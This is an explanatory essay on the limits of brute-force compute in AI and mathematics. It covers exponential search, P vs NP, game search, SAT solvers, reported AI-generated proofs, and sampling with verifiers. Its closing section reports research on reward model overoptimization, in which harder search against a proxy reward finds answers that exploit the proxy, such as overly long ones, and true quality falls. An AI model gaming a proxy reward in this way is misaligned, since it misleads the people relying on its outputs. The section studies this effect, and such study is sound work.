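Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more doubtful that progress could currently sustain itself. They model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They estimate that the loop sustains an acceleration only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised research productivity by about 9%. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold increase, while the threshold requires a fourfold increase.

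They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment suggested that AI was helping Anthropic a great deal. They report that the effect has recently been getting stronger, so the loop could soon become self-sustaining. But they also warn that a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the loop as AI improves, and they note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

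METR's assessment does not remove that concern, because Anthropic's compute supply was growing throughout the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but a company that can buy more chips might not hit one. To judge what would happen on a fixed cluster, Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and AI systems that help with research.

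## Problems that brute force cannot solve

Brute force means trying possibilities one after another, with little or no knowledge of which are promising. A faster computer can try more of them, but some problems would stay out of reach however fast computers became. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell says that a faster machine with a poor algorithm only gets to the wrong answer sooner, and that more data creates more opportunities for wrong answers. He thought software, not hardware, was holding AI back.

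More speed would not have helped Banko and Brill's simplest program. But a good method can also fail because the computer is too slow, as Dean's neural networks did in 1990, and it is impossible to tell from the failure alone whether the method or the computer was the problem. Russell acknowledges part of this in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, where he compares algorithms and hardware to the chicken and the egg, because people invest in faster hardware once they see an algorithm that would be valuable if it ran fast enough. His point about bad algorithms has held up better than his claim that hardware was not the obstacle, since much larger training runs greatly improved language models after 2019.

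The mathematician James Lighthill had made a related objection in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of ways to combine things as the number of things increases. Ten facts can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and 20 in 2.4 × 10^18. Lighthill wrote that in automatic theorem proving, the explosion quickly cancelled out the advantages of more powerful computers. He said only heuristic methods worked, meaning programs that stored a lot of human knowledge about the problem.

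The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied to James Lighthill in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant any device for reducing it. McCarthy's definition allows a program to learn its heuristics instead of getting them from people. Lighthill overlooked this possibility when he judged handwriting recognition completely out of reach, and programs that learned from examples later achieved it.

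More compute may not solve a problem if the number of steps grows too fast with the problem's size, if no program can answer the question in every case, or if the computer lacks needed information or a clear goal.

### Why exponential costs defeat faster machines

If a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by trying every combination, there are 2^n combinations to try, so each additional choice doubles the work. Other methods slow down much more gradually as n grows. Comparing every item in a list of n items with every other takes about n^2 steps, and the school method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^3.

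The last column of this table assumes a computer that completes 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed Russell gives for the fastest supercomputer of early 2019.

| n | n^2 | n^3 | 2^n | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 10^−15 seconds |
| 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 seconds |
| 80 | 6,400 | 512,000 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
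| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1.1 × 10^301 | 3 × 10^275 years |

For n = 100, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need 1.27 × 10^12 seconds, or about 40,000 years, to complete 1.27 × 10^30 steps. It would need at most a billionth of a second for any entry in the n^2 and n^3 columns.

A computer a thousand times as fast would finish the 100-choice problem in 40 years. But ten more choices multiply the work by 2^10, or 1,024, so with 110 choices it would need 40,000 years again. A thousandfold gain in speed therefore adds only about ten to the largest n the computer can handle in a given time. With a method that takes n^3 steps, the same gain multiplies the largest n by ten, and with n^2 steps, by about 32.

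Even if each step took a single operation and every chip ran at its peak speed, the Colossus 2 data centre would need about 27 years for 2^100 steps and more than 27,000 years for 2^110.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how many ways a chess game could unfold. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) sets out the calculation. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black make roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts 40 such pairs of moves, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations.

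Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million variations a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move in chess. His own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. Hsu estimates that modern hardware might be 10^8 times as fast, which still leaves 3 × 10^98 years. A program could avoid some repetition by remembering positions it had reached by another route, but there are far too many to store. Chess programs therefore look only a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning.

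### Is there always a shortcut?

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. Twenty names have 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, but a computer can put them in alphabetical order with fewer than 100 comparisons. Showing that a problem is beyond the reach of computers requires proving that it has no such shortcut, which is extremely difficult.

Computer scientists discuss the question using two categories, P and NP, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) explains in plain terms. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^3. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP.

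Russell gives the example of deciding whether three colours are enough for a map on which no two neighbouring regions may have the same colour. Checking a coloured map is easy, because a program only has to look at each border, but finding the colours may be much harder. Russell estimates that some maps with a million regions might take about 2^1,000 steps. Clever methods therefore help enormously compared with trying all 3^1,000,000 ways to colour the map, but 2^1,000 steps is still far too many to run.

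Suppose a school has to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. We can turn the problem of colouring a map with three colours into this one by treating each region as an exam, each colour as a time slot, and each border as a student who takes the exams for the two regions it separates. A timetable without clashes then gives a valid colouring. A fast timetabling program could therefore colour maps quickly too, so timetabling is at least as hard as map colouring.

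A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in this way in polynomial time. If the problem is also in NP, it is NP-complete. Map colouring and this timetabling problem are both NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for either would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P and NP would be the same.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody had published a proof by 28 November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). A proof is hard to find partly because researchers showed in 1975, 1994 and 2008 that three broad families of techniques cannot settle the question. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow saw no workable line of attack as recently as June 2026.

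On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-generated proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two formulas for an n-by-n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with n, and that the permanent, as the companies proved, cannot. The proofs do not show that the number needed for the permanent grows exponentially.

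A proof that VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether P and NP differ. Ordinary programs can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, which gives them more opportunities for shortcuts, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. But Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks it still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

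A proof that P = NP might not provide a usable shortcut. A method that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but even for n = 2 it takes 2^100 steps. Basu and Sabin also note that even if P and NP are different, AI might find shortcuts for the particular problems that protect encrypted messages.

### Questions no program can answer in every case

An exponential search eventually finishes, but for some questions, no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing's example was the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

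Running a program to find out whether it ever stops gives an answer only if it does stop. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. If no such number exists, the program runs forever, but running it with more compute could not show this, because even after a trillion trillion numbers, the next one might be the exception. A mathematical proof could show that the program never stops.

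Someone might hope to write a checker that analyses a program's code and always works out the answer. Turing proved that this is impossible. In modern terms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program called Checker. Given any program and any input, it always outputs either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. A programmer uses Checker to build another program, called Contrary. The input to Contrary is the text of some program, and Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
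3. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

The proof rules out only a checker that works for every program. Programmers often prove that a particular loop will end, and a checker that may output "don't know" can still be useful.

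A real computer also has limited memory. Without new input, a program that never stops must eventually return the memory to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker could in principle wait for the repetition. But even 1,000 bits of memory have 2^1,000 possible states, so waiting could be as impractical as solving the worst map colouring problem. Russell thinks the halting problem has no bearing on whether computers can be intelligent, partly because human brains seem to have the same limitation.

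### Missing information and missing goals

Some problems are small enough to search completely, but the search still gives no answer. Suppose a spy intercepts an encrypted six-letter message. The sender shifted each letter along the alphabet by a separate random amount and will never reuse those amounts. A laptop could try all 26^6 (about 309 million) possible keys in seconds. But the results would include every six-letter string exactly once, so the intercepted letters would give the spy no reason to prefer "ATTACK" to "DEFEND". To choose between them, the spy needs other information, such as a stolen key.

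Training data can have similar gaps. In the Aventine interview, Russell says MIT researchers tested programs that seemed to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. In many cases, the programs did just as well when given only the border of the picture, with none of the object visible. Background colours and textures were enough to produce the right label, so further training on the same photographs would do little to make a program learn what the object looked like. Photographs of the same objects in different surroundings would be more useful.

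Training data may also lack rare events. Russell told the Carnegie Council in 2020 that a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for about 100 million seconds, and a good one should have no serious accident in that time. A self-driving car on the same schedule that made one serious mistake every million seconds would have an accident about once a month. Russell doubted that a car could become safe enough just by copying human drivers, because some situations would be missing from its examples. He recommended programs that work out the consequences of each action in advance. Extra compute can help with this only if the program has a good enough model of how cars and people behave.

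A computer also needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. Russell points out that a passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport also wants the driver not to run anyone over, without needing to say so. A route-planning program that is given only the destination and the time cannot calculate how much the passenger cares about safety. It has to get that information from people, by asking them or trying to learn from their choices, which is why Russell wants AI systems to remain uncertain about people's goals.

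Sometimes people cannot give a computer a goal because they have no consistent one. Russell imagines someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. A computer can examine all three pizzas instantly, but more compute cannot find the best one, because for each pizza there is another that the person would rather have.

### How much could better hardware help?

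*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) concludes that current computers are far from the physical limits on speed. Russell cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a laptop-sized computer could perform at most 10^51 operations a second. That is 10^33 times as fast as the computer in the table, but because 10^33 is about 2^110, the faster computer could only handle an n that is larger by 110 in the same time.

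If Lloyd's laptop ran for the age of the universe, it could try every combination of just under 230 yes-or-no choices. Russell calculates that it would take 10^242 years to solve the map problem with 2^1,000 steps. The extra speed would make no difference for the halting problem or the six encrypted letters.

Quantum computers, which exploit the behaviour of very small particles, can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. For plain trial and error, however, the best quantum method needs about the square root of the number of attempts an ordinary computer would need. This would reduce 2^100 attempts to about 2^50, a huge improvement, but would reduce 2^1,000 only to about 2^500. Russell concludes that quantum computing helps a little with such problems, but not enough to make them manageable.

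### What the argument does not prove

NP-hardness describes the worst cases. Many large maps are easy. For example, if four regions all touch one another, three colours cannot be enough, and a program can find such a group quickly. A company that solves one kind of problem every day may never encounter the difficult cases.

People also often need only a good answer, not a perfect one. Suppose the school in the earlier example puts each exam into one of the three slots at random. Any two exams have a one-in-three chance of landing in the same slot, so on average the school avoids two-thirds of the possible clashes without searching. A little trial and error would usually do better. But for some NP-hard problems, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard.

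The argument also does not show that computers must remain less intelligent than people. Russell sees no reason to think that humans can solve intractable problems either. He expects most real-world decisions by people or machines to be "halfway decent" at best, because working out the best action at every moment of a life is far too complicated for either.

Faster computers extend the reach of exhaustive search very little, but this is not true of every large calculation. If a computer can search all combinations of 100,000 bits in a year, one that is twice as fast can search all combinations of 100,001 bits in the same time, and one that is a trillion times as fast can manage about 100,040 bits. In Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*, the engineer Robert J. Marks uses this arithmetic to argue that faster computers do little for AI. He applies it to the training of neural networks, which does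 not work by exhaustive search.

If each parameter of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example had only two possible values, there would be 2^400,000,000,000 combinations to search. Training takes only 900,000 steps because the gradient shows which way to adjust every parameter at once. Doubling the compute lets a developer train a model with about 1.4 times as many parameters on about 1.4 times as many tokens, whereas it would let a brute-force search cover only one more two-valued parameter. Finding the best possible parameters is NP-hard even for some very small networks, but developers only need parameters that work well.

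## How heuristics and learning succeed where brute force fails

Programs that play games or prove theorems also need a way to avoid trying every possibility. Chess programmers developed one of the simplest methods, which skips most of the positions in a search and still finds the same move as a full search would.

### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, for example by counting the pieces. It then works backwards, assuming it will choose the move with the highest score and its opponent will choose the move with the lowest. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each player) means scoring 35^8, or about 2 × 10^12, positions.

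Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of that work. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to a score of 3. It then considers move B, and the first opponent reply it checks leads to a score of 1. The opponent can choose that reply or a stronger one, so B is worth at most 1. The program can therefore skip the other replies to B and everything that follows them.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to check every reply to both moves. If it always examines the best move first, it needs to score only 2 × 35^4 − 1 positions, or about 3 million. At 200 million positions a second, that takes 0.015 seconds, compared with about three hours for the full search.

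A program doesn't know the best move before it searches, so it uses heuristics to guess a good order in which to search the moves. It might start with captures, or with moves that worked well in similar positions. A bad guess slows the search but never changes the result.

Even with pruning, the work grows exponentially with search depth. If the moves are ordered perfectly, looking two moves further ahead takes 35 times as long, compared with 1,225 times without pruning. Pruning therefore lets the same computer look up to twice as far ahead.

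### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used plenty of both search and human knowledge, although Sutton presents its victory as a triumph of search over knowledge. The machine had 480 custom chess chips and examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, explained in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It also looked further ahead in the lines of play that seemed most critical, and grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves.

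The same approach did not work well for the board game Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means examining about 2.4 × 10^14 positions. Programmers also had no good formula for scoring a position. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but not at Go.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves to consider and how to score positions. One neural network learned from 30 million positions in human games until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another network learned from those later games to estimate who would win from a given position. The search spent most of its time on moves that the first network rated highly or that had already led to good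 positions. If a network narrows each choice to five moves, looking six moves ahead takes only 5^6, or 15,625, positions.

Training took about four weeks on 50 GPUs. Without looking ahead, the improved first network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that simulated 100,000 continuations for every move. The full AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. But each position took much more calculation to examine, and the version that played the match ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

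AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It searched about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program that searched about 60 million. DeepMind had used 5,000 AI chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games. Much of the compute had moved from the match to training, which had to be done only once.

Learned judgement is less safe than alpha-beta pruning because it can lead the search away from the best move. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, but it lost the fourth game after Lee played a move it had given a probability of about one in 10,000.

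### Old programs on new computers

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions, such as "A or not B". SAT is NP-complete, and trying every combination is hopeless with 100 choices. Yet engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs with far more.

These programs learn from failed attempts. Suppose one tries A = yes and B = yes, works out the consequences and reaches a contradiction. If it can trace the contradiction back to those two choices, it adds the condition "not both A and B". With 100 yes-or-no choices, that one condition rules out 2^98 combinations, a quarter of the total.

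Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared the contributions of programs and hardware in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). They ran three programs from around 2000 and three modern ones on a computer from 1999 and a computer from 2019. Every program had the same 200 problems and the same time limit for each. They solved these numbers:

| Program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
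| Grasp (old) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (old) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (old) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (modern) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (modern) | 98 | 190 |
| Maple (modern) | 77 | 195 |

The old programs solved an average of 80 problems on the new computer, while the modern programs solved an average of 94 on the old one. Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the one from twenty years earlier. The researchers concluded that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

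Better computers and better programs also reinforced each other. The new computer raised the average by 27 problems for the old programs and by 97 for the modern ones. As with the transformer, the combined gain cannot be neatly divided between hardware and software.

The choice of problems affects these counts, and the modern programs were designed for computers with much more memory than the 1999 machine. The comparison also starts with Grasp, a 1996 program that already learned from contradictions, so the results leave out the improvement over earlier programs that did not.

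Linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, provides similar evidence. It can find, for example, the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its supplies of steel and labour. The mathematician Martin Grötschel gave a much-quoted example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a speedup of about 1,000-fold to faster computers and a further 43,000-fold speedup to better algorithms.

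The speedup on a single problem can be extreme. In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues tested programs on many problems and found smaller gains. Hardware had become about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms made solving linear programs about nine times as fast, and about 50 times as fast when some quantities had to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to buy. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined speedup for linear programs and 57% for the whole-number problems. The researchers warned that these averages considerably understate algorithmic progress because they cannot include problems that the old programs would never have finished.

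Progress on the worst cases has been much slower. The subset-sum problem asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Brute force takes 2^n steps. In 1974, Horowitz and Sahni reduced this to about 2^(n/2) by listing the possible sums for each half of the numbers and looking for a pair that reaches the target. For 60 numbers, this method lists about a billion sums per half instead of checking 10^18 combinations. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-generated results, includes a method that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, which is still 2^490 for 1,000 numbers.

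### A question that enumeration settled

Checking a huge number of cases sometimes works if mathematicians first make the problem small enough. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In the 1980s, Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

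Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured in this way, but those up to 7,825 cannot. A single valid colouring proves the first part. To prove the second, they had to rule out all 2^7,825 colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

They first removed numbers that could not affect the answer, such as those that belong to no triple and so can have either colour. They also used symmetry, since swapping red and blue in a valid colouring gives another valid one. They then used heuristics to divide the problem into about a million parts, choosing numbers whose colours would force the colours of many others. A SAT program solved each part, learning from contradictions as it went.

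According to a report in *Nature*, these methods left just under a trillion cases to check. No cluster could have found the answer without the mathematics that reduced the number of cases. The calculation took two days on 800 processor cores and would have taken one core about four years. It produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked.

### Generating and testing with language models

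Language models have made trial and error useful on a much wider range of problems. The user asks a model for many answers to the same question, and software tests each one. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the probability that every attempt fails.

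| Chance per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10^−6 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10^−12 | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

A 63% chance of solving a problem takes about 1/*p* attempts, which is a trillion for the hardest problem in the table. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example wrote 1,000 tokens per attempt, a trillion attempts would use 8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 23 times its training compute. Training that raised *p* from 10^−12 to 0.001 would reduce the number of attempts by a factor of a billion, to about 1,000.

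Checking intermediate steps can help just as much. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right in one attempt is about 10^−12. But if software checks each step before the model goes on, the model needs about four tries per step, or 80 in total.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated sampling on real software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. One model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The chance of success must have differed greatly from bug to bug, because with a 15.9% chance per attempt on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. For many of the 44% left unfixed, the chance was probably close to zero.

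Repeated attempts also help only if the right answer can be picked out. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts produce about one right answer and 999 wrong ones, and choosing the most common answer will not find the right one. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong answers will accept about ten of them for every right one.

Mathematics has unusually reliable proof checkers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found bugs in several of Lean's checkers in 2026. Breitner therefore wrote a new checker, con-leche, in time for the Riemann hypothesis, along with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

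### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Its inputs are points on a plane, and a zero is an input for which the result is 0. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from one well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line. If true, it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

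Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function and found all of them on the critical line, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). One zero elsewhere would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis, but no amount of checking could prove it because there are infinitely many zeros. Patterns in the primes can also hold for a very long time before they fail. A standard estimate of the number of primes below a given number is too high in every case checked directly, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. Mathematicians expect this to happen first at a number with more than 300 digits.

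On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

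Claude started from a method by Stepanov rather than simply trying random proofs until one passed. Stepanov had used the method to prove a related statement about curves in number systems with finitely many elements. It builds a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point on the curve. A polynomial can have only a limited number of zeros, so this limits the number of points.

Being zero "many times over" has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. In the letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he guided the work towards a setting where two ideas from a simpler problem could be combined. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links. Alpöge writes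 that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

The project's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to prove the hypothesis, found a new partial result but not a full proof. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the project got further, but so may OpenAI's result, a better model or more compute.

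Alpöge works at Anthropic, which has enormous computing resources, but he has not disclosed how much compute the work took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. Writing out the final code would account for only a small share. At 20 tokens per line, the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could write 17 million lines with about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about eight days on one modern chip. The reasoning, failed attempts and corrections must have taken far more, and nobody outside the company can say whether they took ten times or a million times as much.

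Alpöge first said that a version of the proof in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke and put the length at about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reported that, as of 22 November, nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge. A reliable checker lets people know that a proof is right before they understand it.

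### Matrix multiplication and the limit of better methods

A better method can also reduce the work in an ordinary calculation. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n^3 steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, though this requires some extra additions. The same method can be used for each block multiplication, so every doubling of n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the number of steps grows as n^2.81. For n = 1,024, the number of multiplications falls from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

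The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Decades of increasingly elaborate work brought the best known upper limit down to 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not construct the method, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) both did.

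Pass's construction starts with multiplying polynomials, which are sums of powers of a variable *z*. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial, A, by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₁₁. The obvious way takes 11 multiplications, but 10 are enough:

1. Multiply A by each of the ten differences P₁ − *z*P₂, P₂ − *z*P₃, and so on up to P₁₀ − *z*P₁₁.
2. Multiply the second result by *z*, the third by *z*² and so on, which only shifts their coefficients, and add everything up. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving AP₁ − *z*¹⁰AP₁₁.
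3. If the polynomials are short enough, AP₁ and *z*¹⁰AP₁₁ involve different powers of *z*, so both products can be read off directly. The other nine follow by subtraction.

This alone gains nothing, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the sum has a gap between the two products, and Pass uses a technique from OpenAI's proof to fit part of a twelfth product into it. Ten multiplications now give 12 outputs. Applying the method in two variables gives 144 outputs from 100 multiplications, and the gain compounds with more variables.

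Pass turns these savings into a method for multiplying matrices. Starting with 10 multiplications, the method can bring the exponent as close as we like to 2.367, which is already below the old record. This value falls to 2.261 with 100 multiplications and 2.251 with 1,000, and it approaches 9/4 as the number of multiplications grows.

On 24 November, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A method with a lower exponent could be used repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by another proof. OpenAI also published a Lean version of the result that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Go Check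 Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that its team rebuilt Lean code from the lower-bound proof and that two checkers accepted it.

Little is known about the compute behind these results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October collection to an unreleased internal model. The company said most of those results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this with Alpöge's months of expert guidance, as cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A single prompt involves little human help, but it may still use a lot of compute because an agent can work on it for a long time.

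The new method will not make AI training cheaper. Pass calls it "galactic", meaning that its overhead is so large that it would save time only on matrices far too big for any real computer. The lower limit applies at every size. According to Maier, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the school method. So no exact method that works for all matrices of that size can cut the number of multiplications by more than a factor of about 360. Any further speedup has to come from faster hardware, from accepting approximate answers, or from special features of the matrices, such as many zeros.

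## When additional compute makes results worse

Proof checkers make it safe to search through enormous numbers of answers, but most tasks have no such checker. Nobody can prove that a summary is clear or advice helpful, so developers often train a second model to score the answers. Searching harder for a high score improves the answers only up to a point.

### Searching for a high score

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores in place of human judgement, which is slow and expensive. Researchers call the score the proxy reward and the answer's actual quality the true reward.

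In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how proxy reward diverges from true reward. They needed the true reward of a great many answers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They then trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. The small models' scores were the proxy reward, and the large model's scores counted as the true reward.

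In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and software picks the one with the highest proxy reward. As n rises, the chosen answers become less typical of what the model normally writes. The researchers measured this distance as

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true reward closely followed the formula

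true reward = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model, and zero is the average for answers chosen at random. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b. At d = a/b, the whole gain has disappeared. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
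| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, picking the best-scoring of 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n sampling, the curve had a different formula but also rose and then fell.

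Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true reward, so a harder search helps less than the proxy suggests but doesn't make answers worse. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens because a hard search finds answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

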